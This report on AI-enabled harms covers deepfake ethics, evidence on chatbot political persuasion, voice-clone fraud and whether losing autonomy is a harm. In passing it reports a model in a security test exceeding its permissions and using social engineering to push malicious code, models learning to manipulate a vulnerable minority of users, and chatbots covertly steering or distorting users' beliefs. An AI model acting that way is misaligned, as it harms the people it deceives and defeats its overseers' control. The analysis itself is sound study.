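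In another case, someone uses a body double and an AI-generated version of a pornographic actor's face to copy, frame by frame, a scene the actor really performed. The copy shows nothing false and reveals nothing new about the actor. Kirkpatrick compares it to a forged cheque. If Ann owes Bob £50 and he forges her signature on a cheque for that amount, he gets only what he is owed, but he has made a decision that was hers to make.

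These cases are meant to show what rival explanations leave out. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins explain the wrong in terms of a person's control over her social identity, but a video that nobody sees cannot affect that. Öhman points to pornography's role in the oppression of women, but Kirkpatrick replies that a secret deepfake of a rich heterosexual man would wrong him too.

Rini and Cohen call the three effects they describe harms, and Kirkpatrick classes their view as a harm-based account. The woman in Öhman's case suffers no illocutionary harm, since she never has to answer for the video. Virtual domination is harder to classify, because if the depiction itself invades her autonomy, as Rini and Cohen suggest, it may do so without her knowledge. They could then agree with Kirkpatrick that the man wronged her and disagree only about whether he also made her life worse. Kirkpatrick thinks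 he did not, because someone she never meets does not affect her welfare by treating her as an object. Others think that things a person never discovers can make her life worse.

On Kirkpatrick's view, someone who agrees to a deepfake that later ruins her career has been harmed but not wronged. People who have lost their speech to illness can likewise authorise a copy of their voice. Without permission, a deepfake wrongs the person it depicts as soon as somebody makes it, even if it is deleted before anyone sees it. If the objection is to harm instead, the fake becomes worse as more people see it or as its target loses more.

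### Private fakes, labels and satire

Öhman's case may not convince people who do not already object to private deepfakes. Story and Jenkins doubt that someone who makes a pornographic deepfake and keeps it to himself does anything inherently wrong, and Kirkpatrick admits that the disagreement ends in an "intuition stalemate". Surveys don't resolve it either. In *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) presented scenarios to 7,231 people, whose judgements varied with who was depicted and how the content was used. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Digitale Gewalt* (2026), 80% of women in the German survey regarded making and spreading intimate depictions without consent as violence, but that figure combines making with spreading, while the philosophers disagree about making a deepfake and keeping it private.

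In practice, however, a deepfake made in private may not stay secret. One of the women in Bangladesh had made playful intimate videos with a boyfriend, using an app. After they separated and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband. She had agreed to make them, but her experience shows how easily a private file can be used against the person it depicts. This risk is a reason to object to making sexual deepfakes in private, even for someone who thinks an act is wrong only if it harms somebody.

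Labels help in some cases. Bariach and colleagues suggest that a clear watermark on a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest could remove much of the harm, because the harm depends on people thinking the arrest happened. A label would have done much less for Ayyub, whose harassers mostly did not need to believe the video, or for Riya. Kirkpatrick adds that a label cannot remove the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible. But a forged cheque is presented as a real payment from Ann, while a clearly labelled deepfake is more like a cheque with "specimen" printed across it, because it is not presented as anyone's real performance. The comparison with forgery therefore gives little reason to object to a harmless labelled fake, though people can still object to a sexual one because of how it uses them.

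Satire poses a problem for any view that gives people authority over their likeness, because politicians could use that authority against cartoonists. Kirkpatrick answers by distinguishing depiction from simulation, and argues that only simulation violates the person's authority. A cartoonist or painter uses their own skill to interpret someone's appearance, while an AI system uses the person's features as raw material for a new performance.

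Kirkpatrick's view protects cartoons, but it makes too much depend on how a depiction is made. In 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a deepfake in which Trump urged Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement and ended by saying that the video was fake. On Kirkpatrick's view, the party wronged Trump, but a much crueller cartoon would not have wronged him. A painter who produced a lifelike sexual picture of a colleague would apparently not have violated the colleague's authority, although she would have much the same complaint as the target of a deepfake.

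It seems better to ask what the image does to the person in it. A joke about a politician's policies comments on something the public has good reason to discuss, and he can usually ignore it. A sexual deepfake is not satire just because its maker finds it funny. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* that many makers do. The investor also has a stronger complaint than Trump, because the savings company used the investor's face to sell a fund and needed savers to believe the recommendation was real.

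## Does this happen outside experiments?

Most of the evidence that chatbots change political opinions comes from studies that paid people to have a conversation they would probably never have started. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment, which is a randomised experiment that takes place in people's ordinary lives rather than in a single survey session. It found that the chatbot had far less influence when it could try to persuade people only when an opportunity arose.

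### Eight weeks of covert argument

The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation.

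The large effects found in survey experiments appeared again when people had the kind of conversation those experiments arrange. Kalla argues that chatbots cannot force anyone into such a conversation, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between them would have a margin of error of about ±0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that margin. On any of these assumptions, the covert effect was well below the open one.

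The covert effect may have been so small because participants seldom mentioned the policy, since people use chatbots for many things besides economics. Or they may have mentioned it often but found the chatbot's arguments unpersuasive. If the topic seldom came up, the result is little reassurance for the saver, who opens her app to ask about funds. Her chatbot can try to sway her every time, and her views on funds are less settled than most people's views on economic policy.

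A more capable model might also find more openings, or use them better. And the average could hide large shifts in a few people. Suppose 2% of the participants were unusually easy to influence and shifted by a full standard deviation, and nobody else shifted. The average would be 0.02 standard deviations, which is smaller than the effect Kalla found. This possibility is serious because models trained on the approval of simulated users have learned to target a vulnerable 2% and behave well with everyone else.

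The result is still important because it comes from the most direct test so far of the fear that a widely used chatbot could quietly turn its users against their own political views. Over two months, the chatbot mostly did not do this on the one policy studied.

### Getting people to listen

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, had argued for a similar conclusion almost three months earlier. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), he argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is harder still. Tadepalli (2026) makes the same case more bluntly in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is hardly any AI persuasion in politics or on social media.

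Experiments are designed so that participants pay attention to the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion studies how attitudes change under "enforced exposure" and ignores whether people regard this kind of outreach as legitimate. Outside an experiment, a voter who resents a message from a campaign's chatbot can delete it.

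Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments treat the AI as a trustworthy source by default, and that their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The second claim is doubtful, because people join survey panels largely to earn money, so taking part is poor evidence of how firmly they hold a view on housing or immigration. But the attention they give the AI is unusual. *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 that summarises a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

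*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes that people who do listen will go on to meet other people and other viewpoints. In an election, the other side can use the same models. Two equally persuasive chatbots might leave average opinion unchanged, but this would be little reassurance about autonomy, because many voters could still have changed their minds in each direction.

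The effects also fade. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Effects on hostility between parties may be even less durable. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports that most effects of its AI conversations did not last. The main exception was a reduction in disagreement over issues, which persisted only when people had heard agreement from the opposing side.

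The table illustrates how these obstacles combine, but it is not a forecast. It multiplies an effect of 10 percentage points, about the average in the largest experiments, by the share of people who have the conversation and by the share of the effect that remains after a month, about 40%.

| Who has the conversation | Share reached | Calculation | Average shift after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody, as in an experiment | 100% | 10 × 1 × 0.4 | 4 pp |
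| Half of all voters | 50% | 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 2 pp |
| As many as answered one campaign's chatbot | 1.7% | 10 × 0.017 × 0.4 | 0.07 pp |
| As many as would discuss politics with an AI | 0.9% | 10 × 0.009 × 0.4 | 0.04 pp |

The share of people reached matters far more than anything a developer could do to the model. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness would raise the shift in opinion from 0.07 points to 0.14. Even if each point on the opinion scale equaled one percentage point of the vote, which it doesn't, a shift of 0.07 points among 300,000 voters would change about 200 votes.

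Some of the assumptions favor a large effect. People who answer a campaign's messages may already support the candidate, and the calculation leaves out the other side's replies. But it also assumes a single conversation. The row for half of all voters would be realistic if people came to rely on one or two chatbots for political information and those chatbots argued openly for a side. Kalla's result suggests that covert argument would have much less effect, at least when users have to raise the subject themselves.

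*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that the obstacles will persist even when nearly everyone uses AI. It argues that most people will still consume little political news, and that AI is more likely to reinforce what they already see and do than to transform it. The prediction is based on how people have treated earlier media. It would be wrong if chatbots drew in people who had previously ignored politics, but there is little sign of that yet.

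### What a persuaded voter costs

The bottleneck argument can be taken too far, because human campaigners face the same difficulties. Most people ignore their leaflets and shut the door on their canvassers, and the effects of their advertisements fade too. A chatbot would be useful to a campaign manager if it won votes more cheaply than the alternatives, even if it couldn't persuade the whole country.

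Simon cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, by Zhongren Chen and colleagues, which estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. At these rates, a campaign with $1 million would persuade about 10,000 voters with traditional methods and between 13,000 and 21,000 with a chatbot.

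This saving is useful but not revolutionary. It is also uncertain, because nobody has measured how much of an effect in a survey persists in a real campaign. The researchers described a video that shifted opinion on an immigration policy by 16 percentage points in a survey. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners to guess how much of that effect would remain a day after people saw the video as a YouTube advert they could not skip. The shift would be 8 points if 50% of the effect remained but only 1.6 points if 10% did, which would make each persuaded voter five times as expensive, all else equal.

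Chatbots could easily lose more of their effect than videos do outside a survey, because a person can leave a chatbot after one message but has to sit through an unskippable advert. If both lost the same share, the comparison between them would still hold even if the dollar figures were wrong.

On the other hand, the estimate may be too high for current chatbots, because Chen and colleagues have since found that newer models outperform standard campaign advertisements. A campaign would still have to find people willing to talk to a chatbot, which would presumably become more expensive once it had reached the keenest.

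### Chatbots and advertising in the 2026 midterms

A few days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Kathryn Watson reported in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* that a growing number of campaigns were using language models to exchange text messages with voters. Campaigns gave the models approved material and instructions. The systems could hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters cared about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

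One of the candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a strongly Republican part of West Virginia. Parsi was "personally pretty against AI" and had drafted a proposal to let local people block new data centres, but decided to use the chatbots anyway because they could make more voters feel that somebody was listening to them. That is an odd reason, since perhaps nobody on the campaign read what a given voter wrote. But it suggests that campaigns wanted chatbots as much for the number of voters they could reach as for their arguments.

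In the one case for which Tadepalli gives figures, the campaign's chatbot reached few voters. Of those targeted, 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people targeted. Without the response rate for texts written by volunteers, we can't tell whether voters were avoiding the AI or political texts in general.

Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker than it looks. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. But the campaigns were using AI as a cheaper way to produce commercials, so the defeat is very weak evidence about conversations, where language models have their advantage. The defeat also doesn't show that the advertisements were useless, because the Republicans might have lost by more without them.

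He also argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing to Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, which counts against any very large effect. However, polls would have picked up voters who changed their minds early, and a four-point error could hide a real effect of half a point in either direction. Half a point is about the most one would expect from advertising.

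Some campaigns tried to influence the chatbots that voters already consult. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes Jordan Haines, the chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that encourages people to stand for office. He says that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. His team built a system to do this, so he has some reason to emphasise how well it can work.

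This route deserves more study than it has had. A voter who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar candidate has sought the information herself and may have no opinion to defend, whereas Kalla's chatbot had to argue against views people already held. Much of the activity is probably harmless. A candidate who publishes clear answers where chatbots will find them is doing what candidates have long done for search engines and newspapers. It becomes more like manipulation if the voter takes the chatbot's reply for an independent judgement when the campaign has arranged for it not to be one.

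Covert foreign campaigns seem to have struggled as well. OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on influence operations that used ChatGPT, and Tadepalli notes that none of the five in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. However, these are only the operations that OpenAI caught, and a successful one might be harder to catch. Similarly, Tadepalli says the AI accounts he sees on social media don't seem to persuade anyone, but he can only recognise the ones that fail to pass for people.

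### Deepfakes in a Canadian election

Researchers can at least count how many people saw a deepfake. Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, the week of the federal election. They ran every image through an automatic detector, then used a language model to sort the flagged posts by apparent purpose.

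The detector flagged 5.9% of the images. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky. These figures cover all AI-generated images, including cartoons and altered logos, so the share of deepfakes in the strict sense is lower. Around half of the flagged posts were unrelated to politics or were harmless political humour and illustration.

Flagged images received only 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones received 0.1%. The accounts that posted the most usually had modest followings. X does not seem to have suppressed the flagged posts, because about 14% of them had disappeared after six months, compared with 13% of other posts.

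Accounts on the political right posted flagged images more than twice as often as accounts on the left (9.2% against 3.9%). Part of that gap arose because left-leaning accounts were concentrated on Bluesky, where such images were rare for everyone. On X alone, the rates were 9.7% for the right and 6.5% for the left, and on Bluesky the left's rate was slightly higher.

In a test on images from the same platforms, the detector recognised 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. Correcting for both errors raises the estimated rate of fakes from 5.9% to about 6.6%, so Livernoche and colleagues are right to call the overall figure conservative. But roughly one in eight flagged images would have been real. On Bluesky, where fakes were scarce, the same correction lowers the rate to about 1.8%.

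More worryingly, the most deceptive images, realistic fabrications that resembled news photographs, were uncommon but attracted more views than most of the other political categories. Livernoche and colleagues conclude that the threat comes from a few credible fakes rather than from the sheer number of fakes. Their data fit that conclusion, but view counts can't establish whether anybody believed the images. The study covers only still images on public platforms, so it would have missed a fake video in a family's group chat or a cloned voice on the telephone.

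### Fraud by imitation

Suppose the saver gets a call in a cloned version of her son's voice, saying that he has crashed a car and needs £3,000 within the hour. The obstacles described in the bottleneck argument give her almost no protection. She will listen because she thinks the caller is her son. The caller can keep her from hearing competing messages by telling her not to ring anyone else, and she needs to believe him only until she has sent the money.

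In the best-known case of this kind, a finance employee at the multinational engineering company Arup paid out about HK$200 million (US$25 million) on fraudsters' instructions. The employee was suspicious of the first message, which asked for a secret transaction, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police described the case in February 2024, and Arup later confirmed that it was the company involved.

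The employee checked a strange written request by speaking to the people concerned, as a careful person would, and the fraud worked by faking that conversation. The employee's reasoning may have been sound throughout, but the payment served somebody else's purpose, and the employee would never have made it knowing who was on the call.

It is much harder to say how common such fraud is. Bengio and colleagues describe the use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, but say that systematic data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. Better accounting would only partly fix the weaknesses in official totals. The totals depend on victims coming forward, and many are too embarrassed to do so. A victim may also never learn whether she heard a voice clone or a good human mimic on a bad line. And a total for impersonation fraud includes money that criminals would have stolen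 anyway with a forged email, so it doesn't measure how much AI has added.

Attackers can also use imitation to get things other than money. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) refers to reports that state-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. It also mentions an incident from the institute's own testing in the summer of 2026. A model trying to solve a cyber security challenge went beyond what it was allowed to do and used social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) to try to get the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code. The institute adds that such examples don't show how effective AI influence is. As in the telephone call, though, the attacker needs one person to agree once.

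### Small averages and grave losses

Suppose that criminals ring a million people with cloned voices, and that one person in 10,000 pays them £8,000. That makes 100 victims, and an average loss of 80 pence across everyone called. A survey of all million people would find almost no change in what they believe or do. A study with 3,160 participants, the size of Kalla's, would have about a 73% chance of including no victims.

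The average effect on voters is a suitable measure of whether chatbots threaten elections, because every vote counts the same. A campaign that drastically changes a few people's views gains only a few votes. Averages are less suitable for measuring the threat from fraud, because a fraudster can make a living from a few people who are strongly influenced, even if most targets never respond.

Manipulation is no less harmful to the person affected because few others are. This is also true of the rare conversations with Claude in which Anthropic found signs that the chatbot had distorted a user's grasp of reality. These could be disastrous for the users involved without showing up in the average opinion of all users. Simon and Tadepalli therefore have good reason to doubt that AI has been swinging elections, but their evidence has little bearing on how safe any particular person is from scam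 calls.

Medicine has a similar problem. A trial with a few thousand patients can measure a drug's typical effect but miss a side effect that affects one in 10,000, so regulators collect reports from doctors after the drug goes on sale. The nearest equivalent for cloned voices would be for banks and police to ask every victim of impersonation what they saw or heard, and to keep any recording.

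## Is losing autonomy a harm in itself?

Someone who sends £3,000 to a cloned voice has an obvious loss, but the saver whose chatbot steers her into the growth fund may have none. Suppose the fund does well, nobody thinks less of her, and she feels no distress because she never learns about the commission. Some philosophers and lawyers claim that something bad has still happened to her, because she did not really decide for herself how to split her savings.

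The claim is that her life goes worse in one respect simply because somebody secretly took over part of a decision that was hers. Showing that the company treated her badly doesn't establish this, because a company can wrong someone without making her life any worse. Showing that manipulated people tend to make worse choices doesn't establish it either, because that would make loss of autonomy only a cause of harm.

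### Why it might be bad for her

The philosopher Joseph Raz gives one reason to think that losing autonomy is a harm in itself. Susser and colleagues quote his line that the idea behind personal autonomy is that "people should make their own lives". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz also held that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions and forms preferences, without interfering with her options. If making one's own life is part of what makes it good, and manipulation undermines this, then a manipulated person's life is worse in that respect even if she has the same money and friends.

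Someone could accept both premises and still doubt that one choice of fund matters much. A life contains thousands of decisions, and a person steered in one of them has still largely made her own life. The argument is stronger when a companion app influences someone's friendships for years.

A second argument starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition of harm as a setback to an interest. Citron and Solove's *Privacy Harms* (2022) quotes his test, which is whether the interest is in a worse condition than it would have been without the interference. The growth fund served the saver's financial interest well, so the relevant interest has to be one in making her own decisions. If she has such an interest, the steering set it back even if she would have put in £700 anyway, because without the steering she would have arrived at that figure herself. But the test can't establish that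 she has this interest.

Feinberg's test also gives an awkward result if a rival app would have steered her in the same way, because this company has then left her no worse off than she would otherwise have been. If every app manipulated its customers, no single company would count as harming anyone. It seems better to compare her with someone who received honest advice.

Susser and colleagues argue that people have an interest in deciding for themselves. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures even if a decorator or a talented graduate student would do it better. They think choices express who the chooser is, and that people would feel estranged from a choice if they knew someone had secretly driven them towards it.

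Scanlon could hire a decorator without losing any autonomy, because hiring one would be his own choice. The interest in autonomy is therefore closer to an interest in knowing, and accepting, who else influences a decision, since it can't be an interest in doing all the work oneself. The saver was happy to take advice from a chatbot, but she never agreed to take it from the growth fund's sales department.

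Susser and colleagues extend the argument to politics. They regard hidden influence on voters as a threat to collective self-government, since elections are supposed to reflect decisions that citizens reach for themselves, and they think it calls for a stronger response than hidden influence on shoppers. This is a good reason to worry about manipulation, but it doesn't support the claim about the saver, because a distorted election harms everyone who lives with the result, including voters who weren't manipulated.

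Whether the arguments about individuals are convincing depends largely on what makes a life go well, which philosophers have long disputed. If only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter, then manipulation that the saver never discovers and that leaves her richer can't harm her. If only getting what she wants matters, the manipulation harms her if she wants to make her own financial decisions, but not if she would happily leave them to anyone competent. If some things are good for people whether or not they want them, autonomy is plausibly one of them, and she has lost a little of it.

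### Autonomy as a separate class of harm

The legal scholars Citron and Solove want judges to count the loss of autonomy as a separate harm. They sort privacy harms into seven types: physical, economic, reputational, psychological, autonomy, discrimination and relationship harms. Autonomy harms restrict, undermine or unduly influence people's choices. The six kinds are coercion, manipulation, failure to inform people, thwarted expectations, lack of control over one's data, and "chilling effects" that discourage people from doing lawful things. The abstract of *Deepfakes* (2025) also says deepfakes endanger individual autonomy, along with reputation, commerce and politics, but the strong steps it calls for are against deepfakes that cause economic or political harm.

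Two of Citron and Solove's comparisons are relevant to the saver. They argue that denying people their day in court harms them even if they would probably have lost. They also point out that courts sometimes protect preferences with little or no market value. In one case, a contractor didn't finish a job, which lowered the property's value by $3,000, but the court awarded $90,000.

The court hearing case is close to the one in which the saver would have invested £700 anyway, because the result is the same but the person has lost her part in reaching it. However, hearings also catch mistakes and give the public confidence in the courts, so there are other reasons to object when a court refuses one. The contract case is less similar because an agreement gave the owner a right to the finished work. The saver may reasonably have expected impartial advice, but nobody had promised it to her.

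Their class of autonomy harms is also very broad. A woman who stops posting photographs because she fears deepfakes has lost something that she and others can notice. A judge could recognise that loss as an autonomy harm and still deny that manipulation harms people who never find out about it and benefit from it.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Researchers at Google DeepMind distinguish process harm from outcome harm when they test models. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, the earlier paper that Akbulut's team draw on, attributes process harm only to the manipulative elements of persuasion, so either kind of harm can occur without the other. For example, a chatbot might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder, which would be an outcome harm without a process harm.

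Akbulut and colleagues write that manipulation "always creates process harm", but it creates outcome harm only if it works and the resulting change is bad for the target.

The earlier paper gives five reasons for developers to concentrate on process rather than outcomes. Long conversations give a model more chances to influence people subtly. People agree more about whether manipulation is bad than about whether many outcomes are. Developers can change how a model argues more easily than they can control what happens afterwards. Less manipulation should also mean fewer bad outcomes. Finally, technology companies have so far paid more attention to outcomes. These reasons are sensible, but they would be just as good if manipulation were only a warning sign of later harm.

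Many philosophers regard manipulation as *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is always a reason against it, even when other considerations outweigh that reason. They consider it wrong because it fails to respect the target's autonomy. The paper infers that, on many accounts, the process of manipulation itself involves some harm.

The inference is incomplete, because someone can fail to respect a thing without damaging it. A burglar who tries a locked door shows no respect for the owner's property, but he hasn't taken any of it. The paper cites Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia entry for the wrongness of manipulation, but that entry treats harm and the loss of autonomy as separate explanations of why manipulation is wrong.

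The paper also describes a more familiar kind of "autonomy harm". A user who comes to rely on an AI for important decisions about work or relationships may gradually know less about her own circumstances, become worse at judging them, and lose the inclination to try. Calling this lasting loss of ability a harm is much less controversial than claiming that a single act of covert influence is harmful even when it leaves her abilities intact.

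### Four results for one saver

Suppose the company tries to get the saver to put £700 in the growth fund instead of the £400 she planned, taking the extra £300 from the steady fund. Over the next year the steady fund gains 2%, while the growth fund gains 10% in a good year or loses 20% in a bad one. The change would leave her £24 richer than her original plan in a good year and £66 poorer in a bad one.

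| | Good result for her | Bad result for her |
|---|---|---|
| **The steering succeeds** (£700) | Good year: she is £24 richer, so there is no outcome harm | Bad year: she is £66 poorer, which is an outcome harm |
| **The steering fails** (£400) | Bad year: she avoids a £66 loss, so there is no outcome harm | Good year: she misses a £24 gain, but the steering did not cause this |

All four boxes involve process harm as Akbulut and colleagues define it. Everyone can agree that the saver in the top right box was harmed, and the only question is whether the harm amounts to more than £66. The top left box is a more direct test of whether losing autonomy is a harm in itself, because only the way she reached her decision could be bad for her there. Raz's argument implies that she has lost something, and so does Feinberg's if she has an interest in deciding for herself.

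### When the attempt fails

The saver in the bottom row seems to have lost no autonomy, since she stuck to her own plan despite the company's efforts. Akbulut's team still count this as a process harm because manipulation is an active attempt to subvert a person's reasoning, but an attempt alone does not deprive her of autonomy.

Susser and colleagues can avoid this difficulty because they don't count a failed attempt as manipulation. They still consider manipulative practices concerning, even if those practices don't always succeed. People object to drunk driving for much the same reason, even when the driver gets home without hurting anyone.

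A partial defence of the DeepMind position is that an attempt at manipulation can fail to change a decision and still interfere with how a person makes it. For instance, the chatbot might frighten the saver about her pension, and she might keep to £400 only because she was too upset to do anything. Or it might annoy her so much that she ignored a good argument for the growth fund. Her reasoning has suffered in both cases, although a researcher who compared her investments before and after would find no effect. But if she never opened the message, it did not affect her reasoning, so it is a mistake to say that manipulation *always* harms its target.

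### A wrong and nothing more

Even in the top left box, the company may have wronged the saver without harming her. Kirkpatrick takes this view of secret deepfakes, and Sophie Gibert defends a related view of manipulation in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023). In the abstract, she connects this wrong with people's rights against interference by others. Philosophers sometimes call these "autonomy rights", but Gibert denies that they are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. On this view, the company can violate the saver's rights without depriving her of any autonomy.

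The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case that seems to support Gibert. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to have done the right thing on balance, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. If so, something is wrong with manipulation even when it supports a person's own decision, and a loss of autonomy doesn't obviously explain what.

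A defender of the harm view could compare Irving to a surgeon. A surgeon's cut is an injury, even though the operation leaves the patient much better off. Similarly, Tonya may lose some control over one evening's decision and gain far more over the rest of her life.

A change to the saver's case separates the two views more clearly. Suppose nobody wants to promote the growth fund, but a software fault hides the steady fund's best years, and the saver invests £700 as a result. If her loss is not getting a fair look at the reasons, she has suffered the same loss here. But if she makes money, many people would probably think the fault did her no harm, yet still object to the chatbot that secretly worked for a commission. They would then be objecting mainly to what the company did, which suggests a wrong more than a harm.

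Proponents can answer that being an instrument of somebody else's plans is bad for a person in a way that being misled by a fault is not. Susser and colleagues come close to this when they say, following Kant, that manipulation treats people purely as means. This reply is consistent, but it makes the harm almost impossible to distinguish from the wrong, so a sceptic could fairly ask what we add by calling it both.

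The distinction between a wrong and a harm matters partly because the two suggest different remedies. A government might forbid hidden steering because it is wrong, even if it harms nobody, as it forbids trespass. But it would be odd to compensate someone who was steered unless she had lost something.

### Advertising would count too

If the chatbot reduces the saver's autonomy, then many advertisements must also reduce their viewers' autonomy. Susser and colleagues accept this. They quote Vance Packard, who in 1957 accused advertisers of exploiting people's "hidden weaknesses and frailties". They think society should stop tolerating this, though some targeting of consumers may be acceptable.

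They also argue that online manipulation is worse than a billboard because an app can exploit one person's particular weaknesses, while a billboard exploits weaknesses that almost everyone shares. One of their examples is Uber, which messaged drivers who were about to stop work. A driver might read that she was $10 away from making $330, an arbitrary target that exploited people's preoccupation with goals. If she drives on, earns the money and is glad of it, she belongs in the top left box of the table. The message seems more intrusive than a billboard because it uses her own earnings and arrives as she is deciding to go home.

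In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, because people constantly use mild forms of it to calm each other's insecurities and get through awkward moments. One can reply that mild manipulation is still a harm, just as a pinprick is still a physical harm. The reply succeeds, but it makes the category of process harm (harm from the manipulation itself, whatever its outcome) less useful. Learning that a chatbot caused some process harm isn't very informative if the harm can be that slight, and the people who write rules about chatbots will want to know how much it caused.

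### Counting the same damage twice

Another objection is that a separate category for autonomy would count the same damage twice, for example by recording both a financial harm and an autonomy harm when the saver loses £66 because of the chatbot. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) allows both entries, since one incident can involve several of its specific harms.

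But one event can harm a person in more than one way. A car crash may leave someone with a broken leg and a ruined car, and an insurer who pays for both isn't counting the same harm twice. The harms are separate because either could have happened without the other. If the arguments for a loss in the top left box are sound, losses of autonomy and money are separate in the same way, because the saver can lose autonomy and make £24, or receive honest advice that costs her £66.

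The objection still applies to some ways of adding up harms. People usually want to make their own decisions partly because they know what suits them, so losing autonomy is bad partly because poor choices tend to follow. If an autonomy score includes the expected losses from those choices, adding the actual losses separately counts them twice. People's anger at discovering the manipulation is also counted twice if the score includes it and it already appears under distress. Leaving both out of the autonomy score avoids this, and what remains might be quite small for a single investment.

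### One case among 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), the largest count of real incidents, sorted the harms in 499 incidents from two public databases into 12 categories. Autonomy was the largest category, with 178 entries, though this may not mean that loss of autonomy is the most common harm from generative AI. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth's presentation of the study, gives the detailed figures.

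| Category | Specific harm | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Impersonation or identity theft | 108 |
| Autonomy | Loss of copyright or rights over one's personality | 69 |
| Autonomy | Loss of autonomy or agency | 1 |
| Psychological | Coercion or manipulation | 4 |
| Political and economic | Political manipulation or interference | 95 |
| Informational | Spread of false beliefs | 68 |

Almost everything under "autonomy" therefore concerns somebody's likeness or work. The category comes from the *Collaborative* taxonomy, which defines it to include control over one's identity and output as well as the ability to make decisions. Only one entry records a loss of autonomy or agency itself, and the four entries for coercion or manipulation are in a different category.

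The figure of four is low partly because of how Li and colleagues recorded harms, and it does not include every incident in which somebody tried to manipulate people. They define harm as an outcome that negatively affects people and their interests, and they recorded at most the two most severe harms per incident. A fraud with a cloned voice could easily be recorded as impersonation and lost money, with no mention that it also took over the victim's decision. Similarly, the 95 entries for political manipulation include deepfakes meant to mislead voters, but the coders recorded the harm to politics.

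One of their examples shows how much their assessment of harm depends on the outcome. A chatbot convinced a user to have her dog put down. The reports did not show whether this was a mistake, so the researchers followed their rule for unclear cases and assumed the worst, that the decision was wrong and the owner had suffered significant harm. Someone looking for a process harm would have asked how the chatbot convinced her, since it could have manipulated her into the right decision or given her honest reasons for the wrong one.

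The databases also depend on people noticing and reporting incidents. Both treat an incident as a single event, so a slow loss of judgement is unlikely to appear in them, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Successful hidden influence is even less likely to appear, because the person who could report it doesn't know about it.

But the small number of recorded cases may also mean that serious manipulation by chatbots is rare. A single database entry could result from ten cases if one in ten were recorded, or from 100,000 cases if one in 100,000 were. A sceptic can add that sensational stories about AI tend to attract attention, and that Kalla's eight weeks of covert argument persuaded hardly anyone.

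Anthropic's study of Claude, *Who's in Charge?*, helps to choose between these readings because its figures don't depend on anyone making a report. It covers 1.5 million conversations from about a week in December 2025. Its rates imply that around 720 of them showed signs that the user's beliefs had actually been distorted, and around 270 showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Not all of these are cases of manipulation, since a chatbot can mislead a user without aiming to. They make up a tiny share of conversations, but they suggest that public databases miss nearly all such events.

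### What a usable measure would need

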